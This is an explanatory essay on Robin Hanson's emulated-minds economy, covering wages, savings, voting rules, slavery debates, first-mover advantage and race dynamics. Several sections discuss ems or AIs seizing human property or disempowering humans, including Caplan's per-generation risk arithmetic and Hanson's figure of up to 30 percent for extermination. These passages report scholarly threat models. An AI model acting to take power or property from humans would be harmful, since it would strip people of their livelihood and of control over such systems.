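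Contracts weaken the case for giant superorganisms, but they wouldn't make many more people suitable as originals. A person must still be willing to sign away the future of most of their copies, and each copy must keep to the agreement when its time runs out. On both accounts, the originals would be people with an uncommon attitude to their own survival. The accounts differ mainly over how closely the copies would work together.

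### Could the first people scanned keep their lead?

Who is emulated first could matter because employers might not switch when a better original comes along. Shulman's experiments suggest a reason. Some training methods would work on anyone, but others would suit the quirks of the mind the trainers tested them on. The more methods of this second kind there are, the harder it becomes for a newcomer to catch up.

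Suppose the first 10,000 people scanned are a random sample, and that output in some job follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. The best of the 10,000 would then produce about 177, and the best person in the world about 228, or 29 percent more. Suppose also that each round of training experiments makes copies of the best early scan 2 percent more productive, and that only half of that improvement carries over to other minds. After 26 rounds, those copies would match copies of the world's best person. Hanson's typical em runs about a thousand times as fast as a human, so a round lasting one year of an em's experience would take less than nine hours, and all 26 would take under ten days.

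All these rates are invented, and real improvements would eventually run out. Hanson also expects minds to grow less flexible with experience, so a clan would periodically have to retrain a younger saved copy, and its lead would last only if it came from knowing how to train that particular mind. But the example shows that even a very large natural advantage might not help someone who was scanned slightly too late.

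The first people scanned may also be an unusual group. Mapping a brain synapse by synapse currently requires chemically preserving dead tissue and cutting it into slices tens of nanometres thick, which Zanichelli and colleagues call inherently destructive. If the first human scans work this way, the people scanned will either have recently died or have agreed to die. Few employers would choose lawyers from this group if they had an alternative, so the first clans could face strong competition once a safer method appeared.

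### Stolen and free minds

Anyone who steals a skilled em's file gains a trained workforce. Shulman expects ems to be more tempting to steal than any software today, because em labour would make up much more of a business's costs than software does now. Hanson thinks most ems would dread such theft, though a few might let anyone copy them for free.

Theft would do little to spread copying to more people, since thieves would take the most valuable minds. A good mind that anyone could copy for free could reduce the number of people copied even further. If the free mind earns just its running cost of 100 an hour, the owner of a rival that is 5 percent better can charge a licence fee of at most 5 an hour. The owner of a rival that is only equally good can charge nothing, and so could not recover the cost of scanning and training it. The person whose mind was free would have a huge number of copies,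 but the profits would go to employers and their customers.

Secure ownership could have the opposite effect. Shulman points out that a superorganism could limit its numbers to keep its earnings high. If Ann's clan stops adding copies before the price of its work falls, Ben's copies can still cover their costs of 100 an hour, and both clans survive. The owners of Ann's clan grow richer, but the clan makes up a smaller share of the em population. A legal limit on copies per original would also leave room for more clans, though Shulman doubts such rules would survive competition from countries without them.

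### What researchers can emulate in 2026

Hanson's argument depends on emulations being able to learn, because otherwise nobody could train them. So far, fly models have not been able to learn. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), a post on a company's website, describes a demonstration in March 2026 by the San Francisco company Eon Systems. A model of 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses controlled a simulated body that walked, turned and groomed its antennae. But the model had no rules for changing its connections with experience, so it could not form a memory.

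The hobbyists' fly demonstrations that followed in September are weaker evidence than they appear. According to Mineault, the maker of one that plays the rhythm game *Beat Saber* said it was overtrained on a single track and did not work on others. In some other projects, a flexible program trained on top of the wiring map produces much of the behaviour, so the map hardly matters. Mineault also warns that flies are a favourable case. Their wiring is very similar from one fly to the next and largely determines what their brains do, whereas much of what the mammalian cortex does depends on learning.

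Choosing the best original also makes sense only if an emulation preserves what makes one person better than another. Even genetically identical flies have lasting individual habits, such as a preference for turning left or right, but the simplest fly model gives every neuron the same settings. MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) describes how a new map lets researchers compare a male brain with a female one in unprecedented detail. This is a start on finding out how brains differ, but Janelia's *Male CNS Connectome* comes from a single male, and comparing one male with one female can't separate the effects of sex from those of individuality. If early human emulations were as crude as the simplest fly model, the quality of the scan could matter more than the talent of the person.

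Researchers are still mapping fragments of mammal brains. Zanichelli and colleagues reported that the largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain was one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2 percent of the whole brain, with roughly 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Projects under way aimed for ten cubic millimetres. Recording brain activity is further behind. Nobody had recorded more than 90 percent of an animal's neurons individually at the same time, and the record for mice was about a million neurons, or roughly 1 percent.

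The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm map to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so mapping one at $100 per neuron would cost $8.6 trillion, even if human neurons were no harder to trace. At one cent per neuron it would still cost $860 million. As long as scanning a person costs hundreds of millions of dollars and copying the result costs only thousands, builders will have a reason to scan few people, whether or not those people are the most talented. Employers could search all of humanity for the best worker in each job only if scans became much cheaper.

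## What would happen to the people who are not copied?

In Hanson's scenario, nearly everyone alive when ems arrive would have few em descendants or none. Ems would make human work almost worthless, so people could no longer earn a living, but most could end up richer because ems would also make the property that humans already own far more valuable. Humans would still lose influence, because ems would soon outnumber them, think faster and make most day-to-day decisions.

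### Why pay falls to the cost of hardware

Suppose a bookkeeper earns $200 a day, and an em can do the same work on hardware that costs $2 a day. The first employer to run such an em saves $198 a day, so its competitors start running them too. Employers keep adding copies, and the growing supply lowers the price of a day's bookkeeping to about $2, the subsistence wage of an em. A human who needs $30 a day for food and housing can't live on that. Comparative advantage may leave the bookkeeper with useful work, but it doesn't guarantee that the work will pay enough to live on.

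In a book passage that Econlib reprinted, Hanson assumes that enough ems are willing to copy themselves to fill new jobs, and that ems have not organised to avoid competing with one another. A cartel of clans or a legal limit on copying could therefore keep wages up. Without either, pay would also become more equal, because employers could copy the most skilled em as easily as any other. Hanson expects employers to hire more lawyers and fewer janitors than today, since lawyers would no longer cost much more than janitors.

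The number of ems could keep growing even if nobody wanted as many as possible, because employers would only have to add a copy whenever it brought in more money than it cost. This answers a reader of one of Caplan's (2016) posts, who argued that Malthus's theory relied on people having many children and that birth control had broken it, and who asked why ems would want there to be as many ems as possible.

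*Liberalism Forever* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) gives two reasons why advanced AI might not ruin human wages. If plenty of valuable work remained and the AIs' time were scarce, people could earn a lot by taking over the less valuable tasks. Customers might also prefer a human for some services, and pay more for one as they got richer. The first reason doesn't apply in Hanson's scenario, where copying continues until another hour of an em's time is worth only the cost of the hardware it runs on. The second might, because humans with large investments could hire other humans as nurses, teachers or musicians, but those jobs would depend on the investors' tastes.

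### Living on savings

Humans would at first own everything the em economy grew from, including land, shares, bonds and patents. In *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth*, Hanson (2016) writes about robots in general. He says asset values should double about as fast as the economy, but people without enough assets, insurance or charity could starve. For ems, his working assumption is that the economy doubles every month.

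Suppose two people have just lost their jobs. Vera has $10,000 in shares and Tom has no savings. Each needs $1,000 at the start of every month, at constant prices, and Vera's remaining shares double in value by the end of each month.

| Months after ems arrive | Size of the economy | Vera's savings | Vera's share of world wealth (start = 100) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1 | $10,000 | 100 |
| 1 | 2 | $18,000 | 90 |
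| 3 | 8 | $66,000 | 83 |
| 6 | 64 | $514,000 | 80 |
| 12 | 4,096 | $32.8 million | 80 |

After a year, Vera is more than 3,000 times richer, but her relative gain in wealth is only 0.8, because she spent some of her money while the rest of the economy reinvested everything. If she spent half her savings every month, she would live on $5,000 a month indefinitely, and her share of the world's wealth would halve each month.

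Tom can't pay for the first month. A small difference in savings has a large effect at this point. Someone who started with $1,900 would run out after four months, while someone with $2,100 would have more than $400,000 after a year. Supporting Tom at the start, when he needs help, would cost Vera a tenth of her savings. By the sixth month it would cost her only 0.2 percent.

Hanson told Klein (2016), in *Q&A With Robin Hanson*, that the change could happen within five years once it began, so everyone should have assets or insurance beforehand. An insurer would need to invest in the em economy, or it would have nothing to pay out when millions of people claimed at once.

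Vera's good fortune depends on two assumptions. The first is that her living costs stay the same. If they doubled every month along with the economy, her $10,000 would last only ten months. Hanson expects ems to crowd into a few dense cities and leave most of the Earth to humans. That would keep land cheap, but humans and ems would still compete for energy.

The other assumption is the speed of growth, which Hanson bases partly on earlier jumps in growth and partly on how fast machines could copy themselves. Caplan would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's growth rate, because zoning, regulation and scarce resources would get in the way. Hanson replies that similar obstacles delayed farming and industry but did not stop them. At twice today's growth rate, savings would double about every seven and a half years, and Vera would need about $130,000 to live on her returns. Wages might also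 fall more slowly, because the hardware would take longer to build. But if wages still fell, far more people would be in Tom's position.

### Who would pay for Tom?

Goldstein and Salib expect democracies to support people like Tom, because voters do not want to starve and most of them would be in similar trouble. In a 2025 paper on "gradual disempowerment", Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues warned that a state funded by taxes on AI profits would have little reason to represent its citizens, much like some oil states. Goldstein and Salib give two replies, both of which assume that the voters are human. First, such oil states own the oil and need only a few people to extract it, whereas if citizens owned the AIs, the government would depend on them to pay their taxes. Second, if one company owned all the AIs, the majority could vote to tax or seize its profits.

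In his 2015 blog post *Em Redistribution*, Hanson doubted that ems would redistribute much among themselves. Most redistribution aims to reduce differences in individual income, which would be small among ems on near-subsistence pay. Clans would differ enormously in size, resources and respect, but societies almost never redistribute from families with many descendants to families with few, and rarely from big cities or firms to small ones.

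Taxing by individual income could even favour the largest clans. Suppose Ann's clan has a million copies who each earn 1. Ben is not good enough for em jobs, but he pays to make five copies of himself, as Hanson thinks many people might, and gives each an income of 10. The government takes a tenth of every em's income and shares the money equally among all the ems. Each of Ben's copies pays 1 and gets back about 0.1. Ann's clan gains what Ben's copies lose, although its total income is 20,000 times theirs.

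Ordinary humans would be in the same position as Ben's copies. A typical em would have less money than the poorest human, so a system that compared incomes would move money from humans to ems. Officials could allow for the higher cost of keeping a human alive. But Hanson points out that they might then encourage or require people who need aid to become ems, because supporting an em is cheaper. For example, they might offer Tom a brain scan instead of a pension.

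Over the past two centuries, big increases in top income tax rates mostly followed wars in which more than 2 percent of the population served. The top American rate, for example, rose from 15 to 67 percent in 1917. Hanson infers from this pattern, though he calls the inference weak, that the amount of redistribution in an em city might depend on how often it fought large wars.

Hanson's claim that societies leave large groups alone is truer of the groups' money than of their power. Goldstein and Salib mention that the United States broke up Standard Oil, and that its Senate gives small states as many votes as large ones. Similar rules could limit a clan's influence without taxing it. Governments could also act earlier, by regulating how many ems the owners of the em economy create. A reader of Hanson's post asked why a government able to tax those owners would not do this instead.

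### Would humans still be in charge?

Caplan thinks Hanson is wrong to describe humans as "marginalized". He argued that nobody would call foragers marginalised if they owned 90 percent of the industrial world's assets, even if none of them ran a company, and that nobody pities the main shareholders of General Motors for not assembling cars. Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em* that he had borrowed the words of audiences who disliked humans no longer being at the centre of the action, even when they understood that humans could own most of the em world for a while. In a comment on Caplan's review, he added that shareholders have limited control over public companies today.

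The difference in speed would weaken the owners' control much further. If a human owner checks on the business once a day, an em running a thousand times faster does the equivalent of nearly three years of work between checks. Peter McCluskey, a reader of Caplan's post on Econlib, compared this to the longest sailing voyages of past centuries, when owners had to trust their captains. He expected companies that waited for human decisions to lose out to companies run by ems. If an owner appointed other ems as supervisors, control would pass to those supervisors.

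Caplan answers that the ems would obey, because humans would copy docile people and then breed them for obedience like farm animals. Humans could also use threats. Slave owners have usually been unsure how much a slave could produce, which made harsh quotas wasteful. An owner who killed everyone below the 90th percentile of output would lose nine-tenths of the workforce. With ems, the owner could make a few dozen copies, see what they achieved when their lives depended on it, and demand as much from every later copy. Caplan cites Stalin's nuclear scientists, who feared execution and built the bomb quickly, as an example of terror working on a complex task.

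Hanson replied in *The Future of Slavery* after reading about the economics of slavery. Controlling slaves entirely through pain worked well for simple tasks such as rowing galleys or picking cotton. For work that required judgement or care, owners more often let slaves make their own decisions and keep some earnings. Most em jobs would be complex, so he expects debt or ordinary employment to work about as well as slavery. He also found little sign that employers or slave buyers had valued docility much. In personality research, docility correlates most strongly with neuroticism, which is associated with lower productivity.

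Hanson also wrote that slaves were usually a minority even where slavery was common, and put them at about 10 percent of the American South. That figure is far too low, since the 1860 census counted almost 4 million slaves among about 12 million people in the slave states. Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, called some of the review's statements "simply wrong". The historical record is therefore less reassuring than Hanson thought, though his point about complex work does not depend on the percentage.

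A better reason for doubting Caplan is that owners would gain little from enslaving ems. Owners profit from a slave when the work is worth more than the upkeep. If competition has already pushed an em's pay down to the cost of its hardware, the owner saves almost nothing by refusing to pay it. As a reader of Hanson's post pointed out, if ems earned 0.1 percent more than subsistence, guards costing that much would use up the whole profit. Owners might still use force to make ems work harder, so the dispute depends on whether fear makes skilled workers more productive.

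The first ems would also have a say in how they are treated. Hanson argues in *Caplan Debate Status* that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the people scanned would either expect decent treatment or have been killed against their will. This protects ems only at the beginning of the em era. He concedes that attitudes could change, and that if the law allowed slavery, copies of a single enslaved em could fill every job where slavery was profitable.

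Whether humans lose influence therefore depends partly on who gets copied. In Caplan's summary of the dispute, robot-like ems would leave humans in charge of politics and business, whereas ems with ordinary human personalities would probably do terrible things to the first humans who met them. Hanson would be wrong that humans lose influence if ems were robot-like, and wrong that humans gain materially if ems had ordinary personalities.

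### Would ems respect human property?

Hanson hopes that humans would become the retirees of the em world. Workers today don't kill retirees and take their savings, partly because they have personal ties to them and partly because doing so would threaten the laws and financial system everyone relies on. In an earlier post about robots, Hanson compared living among far more capable beings to choosing a country to retire in. A retiree has few skills to offer and mainly needs neighbours who respect property. He argued that robots would have good reason to preserve the law protecting humans' property if they used the same law to keep the peace among themselves.

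Some ems would also retire, after careers of perhaps a century or two of experience, and live more slowly and cheaply on their savings. Suppose Vera and a retired em own shares in the same fund. A government that confiscated the whole fund would take property from both, so the retired em has a reason to defend Vera's property.

But the government could confiscate only the shares that humans own. In North America, European settlers' courts protected deeds and contracts among settlers while their governments took Indigenous land. A legal system can protect the strong while excluding the weak, especially when the two are easy to tell apart. Hanson said his hope depended on close legal, financial and social ties between humans and ems. He also noted that ems, unlike today's workers, would not expect to join the retirees they were supporting.

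Caplan's strongest objection is that ems would go through many generations in each human year, so a small risk per generation would add up. He calculated that if each generation had a 0.5 percent chance of seizing human property, the chance would be about 40 percent in each human year. That figure assumes about 100 em generations a year. At Hanson's typical speed, an em experiences 1,000 years in one human year, or 40 generations of 25 years each, and the risk is 18 percent. To keep the yearly risk below 1 percent at that speed, the risk per generation would have to be no more than about one in 4,000.

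The calculation assumes that each generation faces the same independent risk. If the danger were mostly in the first few generations, before customs had settled, the yearly risk would be lower. Caplan expects the opposite, because ems would develop an identity and social ties separate from those of humans. Hanson did not dispute the arithmetic. He answered that a "reasonable hope" is not a guarantee, and that he could say little about what would follow the em era, which might last only a year or two. After they debated in October 2016, Caplan (2016) reported that Hanson saw a 30 percent chance of ems exterminating humanity within a year. Hanson commented that he had meant at most 30 percent.

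*Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) draws a similar conclusion about digital minds in general. If wars, revolutions and seizures of property were as frequent on digital timescales as they have been on human ones, a human would have to survive an implausible number of them. Keeping humans safe would then require institutions far more stable than any in history. One of the paper's suggestions is "treaty bots", AIs that both sides build or inspect and that then enforce an agreement permanently.

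Legal rights for ems could also help. Salib and Goldstein (2026) used game theory to argue that under current law, humans and AIs would each do best to disempower or destroy the other, even though fighting would do great harm. Giving AIs the right to own property, make contracts and sue would give them something to lose in a conflict. If the same is true of ems, the enslavement that Caplan expects would make human property less safe, unless the ems were as docile as he thinks.

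Humans might also be safer with a smaller share of a much larger economy. According to *Human Legacies*, ems could easily buy the rest of the Earth but would not care to. That is plausible if humans own a tiny part of the economy. But if they own most of it, as Hanson thinks they could at first, trillions of ems living near subsistence would be working largely for the benefit of a few billion idle owners, and taking the owners' property would be worth a great deal.

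### Votes and welfare when minds can multiply

Ems might be able to take human property legally. Shulman and Bostrom point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020) that under ordinary democratic principles, digital minds would soon be a huge majority of voters and could rewrite the rules on property and welfare.

The table shows how much the voting rule matters if there are 8.2 billion humans and a trillion ems, all copied from 1,000 originals and running at 1,000 times human speed.

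| Voting rule | Humans' share of the vote |
|---|---:|
| Each original has one vote, shared among all copies | over 99.999% |
| Ems as a group get half the votes | 50% |
| Every human and every em has one vote | 0.8% |
| Votes weighted by speed | 0.0008% |

Shulman and Bostrom suggest the first rule as one way to stop people from winning elections by creating voters. Goldstein and Salib propose capping AI votes, as the second rule does, and limiting AI reproduction. They also suggest denying the vote to AIs that merely do what a particular person wants, since otherwise whoever could buy the most computing power could buy an election. Hanson expects em democracies to use the last rule. The first rule would leave a trillion ems with almost no say, and it is hard to see why they would keep accepting it.

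Welfare payments raise the same problem. Suppose a government has $82 billion a day for a basic income, enough to give each human $10. If a trillion ems have an equal claim, everyone gets about 8 cents a day, which might be enough for an em to live on but not a human. A growing economy doesn't solve this, because people can make more copies whenever there is money to support them. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that governments would have to favour humans, limit copying, or both.

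Shulman and Bostrom recognise that favouring humans over emulations would be hard to justify. They hold that two beings with the same abilities and experiences have the same moral status, whatever they are made of, and a good emulation would meet that test. Limits on copying are easier to defend. If people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, they think societies would restrict births, perhaps by requiring parents to set aside enough money in advance to support each child. Emulations could face the same rule without being treated as inferior.

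Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise that gives 0.01 percent of resources to humans and the rest to digital minds that get far more well-being from them. In Hanson's economy, which doubles about every month, humans as a group would be back to their original wealth after 13.3 doublings, or a little over 13 months, and nearly 1,700 times richer after two years. Their relative gain in resources would be 0.0001. Before the transition, people with very different values could find this attractive, but it would be hard to ensure that the digital majority keeps the bargain later, when it could take the last 0.01 percent. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of digital minds that want to keep it. With ems, that would mean copying people who could be trusted to keep a promise to the uncopied for what the ems would experience as thousands of years.

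## Could the first group to build emulations take most of the gains?

Humans can live off an em economy only if they own part of it, and one company or country might end up owning nearly all of it. In 2008 Hanson thought such concentration very unlikely. He forecast in *Outside View of Singularity* that the next transition would take a few years at most, and that the economy would then double every one to four weeks or so. He expected only moderate inequality, "nothing like a basement AI taking over the world".

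Hanson used what psychologists call the outside view, which judges a case by the record of similar ones. Someone planning a new kitchen takes the inside view by adding up the days each job should take, and the outside view by asking how long other people's kitchens took. The outside view usually gives a longer and more accurate estimate, because a plan leaves out whatever will go wrong. Hanson thought that nearly everyone writing about the distant future took the inside view and forgot how quickly errors build up in a long chain of imagined details. By his count, first movers had gained less in each successive transition, so he expected them to gain little in the next. He also expected people to make excuses for treating it as an exception, as they had for internet companies during the dotcom boom.

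The outside view works best with many similar cases, and Hanson had four at most, including the growth of animal brains. He allowed for this in his published debate with Yudkowsky, giving a probability of a quarter to a half that the pattern of past growth would not continue. But he gave less than a 1 percent chance that a single AI written by programmers would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and thought Yudkowsky gave it more than 10 percent.

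### Builders and originals

Hanson's 2016 forecast of greater inequality doesn't contradict this, because in 2008 he was writing about the firms and countries that build the new technology, and in 2016 about the people whose brains they copy. Suppose 50 firms license Ann's brain file and run equal numbers of copies. Every worker is then a copy of Ann, but each firm has only 2 percent of the business. If one firm owned the only working emulator and ran one copy each of a million people, those people would have equal numbers of copies, but the firm would have all the business.

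Hanson expected some builders to do better than others. In the 2008 debate, he wrote that ems would cause much more inequality than computers had, and that the leading project might earn trillions. He thought a leading country might dominate the world as much as Britain once did.

One of his reasons for expecting moderate inequality, the falling number of generations in each doubling, does fail for ems. If a generation is the time it takes to copy a mind, and that is ten minutes, a one-month doubling contains about 4,300 generations, compared with about 0.6 for industrial output and 10,000 for foraging. If a generation is 25 years of experience for an em running at 1,000 times human speed, it lasts nine days, and a doubling contains about 3. Copying time is the better guide to how fast one worker can displace another, since an employer can erase Ben and load Ann on the same computer. But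 this speed matters mainly for competition between clans, while a builder's lead depends on how long its rivals take to get their own ems.

### What a one-year lead would be worth

Hanson expected dozens of groups to try once a project with a 1 percent chance of success cost less than a billion dollars, and he expected most of them to fail within a decade. He couldn't imagine many ways to emulate a brain, so he thought rivals would use similar methods and the winner would be at most about a year ahead.

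If the leader doubles every month, everyone else doubles every 15 years, and the delay is one year, the formula for the first movers' advantage gives a factor of 2^(12 − 1/15), or about 3,900. In that year, the leader doubles 12 times while the others grow by about 5 percent. The same formula gave factors of 2 to 10 for farming and industry.

The leader's resulting share of the world economy depends on its initial size. World output is roughly $100 trillion a year, so a firm producing $1 billion accounts for 0.001 percent of it.

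| Leader's share at the start | After a 3-month lead | After a 6-month lead | After a 12-month lead |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.001% (a firm producing $1 billion a year) | 0.008% | 0.06% | 3.8% |
| 0.01% (a firm producing $10 billion a year) | 0.08% | 0.6% | 28% |
| 1% | 7% | 39% | 98% |
| 25% (about the share of the United States) | 72% | 95% | 99.9% |

Hanson's own figures therefore come close to the takeover he rejected, at least if the leader is a large country. He avoids that conclusion by arguing that most of the year would pass before fast growth began. The first em would be very expensive, and its builders would have to make it cheaper than a human professional before they could sell its work. Regulators might then take months or years to approve it, and customers would need time to reorganise around it. The first team to emulate a brain might not be the first to sell ems, or the first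 to make them very cheap.

If the leader doubled only twice during its year ahead, its advantage would be less than fourfold. Hanson has since made his forecast less abrupt. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a critic's reply, quotes him describing a transition of roughly a decade, after which the economy may double "every few months or faster". At one doubling every three months, a one-year lead would give the leader a 15-fold advantage.

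### Could rivals copy within months?

Latecomers would have to copy ems within about 3.3 months to do no worse than in the industrial example with a 50-year delay. No industrial technology on record has spread that fast. Even for inventions from 1980, Comin and Mestieri's trend implies that non-Western countries start using them more than three years after Western ones, which is enough time for around 40 monthly doublings. Catching up in income takes far longer. Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026) notes that Mali's income per person was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today.

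A rival could build its own emulation or get hold of the leader's. Building one involves physical work that is hard to speed up. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo on LessWrong, estimates that even with help from superhuman AI, a first human emulation would take at least six months and probably more than a year. Chemically preparing the tissue takes several weeks. Imaging a whole brain would need about 16,000 microscopes to finish within a year, or four times as many to finish in three months. A rival who knew the leader's methods could skip much of the testing but would still have to scan a brain.

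Stealing the finished file would be quicker. The memo puts the data for one em at 3 to 5 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). Inside a data centre, the thousands of chips that hold an em could copy it in parallel within minutes, but a thief using a 10-gigabit internet connection would need four to seven weeks, during which the leader might double once or twice. The thief would also need 10,000 to 40,000 chips comparable to Nvidia's H100, an AI processor, to run a single copy at human speed. Theft could therefore keep the leader's advantage small, but only over rivals that already had very large data centres.

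Once ems are cheap, the leader can also have them work on improvements at many times human speed, while rivals still rely on human engineers. Rivals' efforts to copy the leader would speed up in step with growth only if they could rent or steal the leader's ems early on.

### Does the record apply to minds?

Yudkowsky accepted the outside view for ordinary projects, where people are too optimistic and similar troubles recur. He argued that it fails when the causes behind the past record change. Computer chips have improved at a fairly regular pace for decades, but human engineers produced that record. If engineers thought a million times faster, he would expect chips to improve faster too, although he could not say by how much. He called this reasoning the "weak inside view". It traces causes and draws only rough conclusions, and only when the arguments strongly favor one side.

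His objection applies well to Hanson's forecast about sharing. Both growth and copying have so far depended on how fast people think and learn. Ems would speed up both, and we can't tell from the record which would speed up more. This removes a reason to expect moderate inequality, but it doesn't show that anyone would take over.

Hanson's counterexample was Douglas Engelbart, whose team set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help it build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. It never got far ahead of the rest of the world, and broke up after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small improvements, which usually come from a large community. Yudkowsky thought that whether a group gets far ahead depends mainly on how quickly its output makes it more capable.

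Ems could make that feedback much stronger, as Carl Shulman pointed out in a guest post in the same debate. When an em engineer costs less than a human one, the project can staff itself with its own product. In his model, knowledge is the number of researcher-years spent so far, and it grows each year by

*h* × *e*

where *h* is the amount of hardware and *e* is the number of em researchers that each unit of hardware can run. Greater knowledge raises *e*.

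Suppose a project has used 10,000 researcher-years and can now run 100,000 em researchers. It doubles its knowledge in about five weeks. If that lets the same hardware run twice as many ems, the next doubling also takes five weeks. If the hardware can run only 1.5 times as many, the next doubling takes seven weeks, and progress gradually slows. If it can run three times as many, the next doubling takes three and a half weeks, and progress speeds up. Growth is therefore steady only if each doubling of knowledge also doubles the number of ems the hardware can run. Hanson expected ems to become perhaps a thousand times cheaper before further savings got hard to find. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could cut costs that much without understanding the brain well enough to improve on it.

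The world has too few chips for such a burst today. At the memo's middle estimate of 20,000 chips per em, 100,000 em researchers would need 2 billion chips, about 50 times the world's estimated stock for the end of 2026.

### Secrets on a guarded server

The reader who contrasted farms and mills with software on a company's own computers thought AI would create more inequality than farming or industry had. Companies could even put the software in robots with tamper-proof hardware. Ems would share some of this protection. A client who hires an em lawyer sees the contracts the lawyer writes, but can learn almost nothing from them about how to emulate a brain.

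Hanson accepted that some secrets last, but he argued that human projects leak far more to one another than early humans leaked to chimpanzees. Shulman answered that organisations often keep technical secrets for months, which is all a leader would need. He said the Manhattan Project kept its secrets from Germany better than from the Soviet Union because many of its scientists sympathised with communism. He argued that an em project could scan only loyal people, test their copies exhaustively, and keep restoring them from saved files before their views could drift. Hanson doubted that a company seeking profit would choose people for extreme loyalty, and noted that twins fight and ideological movements split.

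A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* expects leaks and spying to fall sharply when AIs replace a laboratory's human staff, because no human would then know the secrets. This is less certain with ems, which would have human reasons to talk. If a million copies of one engineer did all the research, the leading group would have to judge only one person's character, but a mistake would leave it with a million possible informers.

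### Races to build the first em

The more a short lead is worth, the less willing builders will be to slow down. If economies double every 15 years, a project that stops for three months to test its work loses about 1 percent relative to its rivals. If the leaders' economies double every month, it loses seven-eighths. Shulman expected governments to see this and take over any private project close to success. He thought an arms race could end safely only if countries agreed to inspections or could trust the leader's motives. Hanson replied that nuclear weapons are good only for war, whereas firms and countries would adopt ems for the same reason they adopt any cheaper technology.

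*Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (Eckersley and Sandberg, 2014) looks for policies that would make the technology safer, and concludes that emulation is probably safer if it comes sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. The world's AI chips could run an estimated 2,000 ems in 2026, so a breakthrough now would give the leader a small and very expensive workforce. A breakthrough after a thousandfold increase in computing power could give the leader two million workers at once.

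Eckersley and Sandberg think publishing the methods makes emulation safer if owners can protect their computers, but may make it more dangerous if anyone can easily steal computing time. They tentatively favour open research and free software. In the formula, open methods would shorten the delay before others copy, though rivals would still need the microscopes and the chips.

Someone might also race to build an em to get ahead of AI. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* allows that this could be worthwhile if another group had already worked out the brain's dangerous algorithms but had not yet turned them into a destructive AI. An emulation project would then reveal little that was both new and dangerous.

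### One country or company outgrowing the rest

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines the same question for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all human work. It starts from the possibility that growth keeps getting faster. Under steady exponential growth, the leader stays ahead by the same ratio once others have copied its technology. If a country's growth rate instead rises with its output, the larger economy's lead keeps growing even when every country has the same technology.

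Suppose two blocs don't trade with each other. One produces 60 units and the other 40, and each one's growth rate is proportional to its own output. By the time the larger has doubled to 120, the smaller has reached 60. When the larger reaches 6,000, the smaller is still below 120, and the larger's share of total output has risen from 60 percent to 98 percent.

The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if it stood alone, other countries could trade among themselves as a larger combined economy and outgrow it. To avoid this, it would first need to produce more than half. Forethought considers that plausible, since a gain in share like Britain's in the industrial revolution would take the United States to about 70 percent.

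The objection Forethought takes most seriously is that other countries would copy the leader's technology. American AI would be worth most when combined with factories and workers, and most of those are abroad. An American system might teach workers in Germany to build robots in a German factory, which would leave the robots and much of the know-how there. To stop this, the United States would have to block sales that American companies wanted to make. Forethought concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to prevent copying. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) describes a plan for "American AI dominance", but the plan includes exporting the technology, which could make copying easier.

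The policy writer Anton Leicht is less hopeful about buyers. In *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, he expects countries that own the most advanced AI to keep pulling ahead, while other countries remain customers at best.

A single company would find it harder. In Forethought's example, a company with $1 trillion of machines and buildings competes with a world that has $400 trillion. If the company doubled this capital every month for nine months, it would have $512 trillion. Forethought at first thought this unlikely, because it expected such capital to double about once a year soon after AGI, which would give the company only $1.7 trillion after nine months. It later judged the company's chances better, because AI might already have improved itself a great deal before the building began.

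*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) simulates two blocs, one with a head start of 3 to 24 months, to test how long a lead lasts. Copying erodes the leader's technological advantage, but using AI more widely teaches the leader how to improve it, and better AI encourages wider use. When hardware is plentiful, the lead grows if the product of these two feedbacks exceeds the product of the rates at which the leads in technology and in use would otherwise fade. If both leads would fade by 20 percent a year, the threshold is 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04, so two feedbacks of 0.3 each, with a product of 0.09, would be enough. Even fairly fast copying may therefore not close the gap.

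The blocs converged in about a fifth of the simulations, and in about half the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. Those shares are not probabilities, because they depend on the range of growth rates Sytsma chose for the technology lead. Sytsma drew the lead's own growth rate evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so the lead widened by itself from the start in five-eighths of the runs, and these runs produced 96 percent of the hundredfold gaps. The more useful result is that a lead lasts when feedback widens it faster than copying narrows it, in which case even a three-month head start can be enough to create a lasting lead.

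### If AI comes first

In 2008 Hanson guessed that emulation would take two to six decades and would arrive before AI that programmers wrote directly. AI has since advanced far faster than emulation. Ten years after his book, he said in Info-Tech's *AI Is Probably the End of Humanity (and Why That's OK)* that he had come to fear, and perhaps expect, that emulation would take longer. He still saw "a substantial chance" that the first human-level AI would be an emulation.

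That now looks optimistic. The LessWrong memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* expects AGI within 20 years, and probably within 5 to 10, and sees almost no chance of a human emulation before then. The earliest expert dates it reports for a human brain are in the mid-2040s, and those are mostly for simulating a few seconds of activity. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* expects emulations of flies or fish larvae within years, but counts only a few hundred researchers in the field worldwide.

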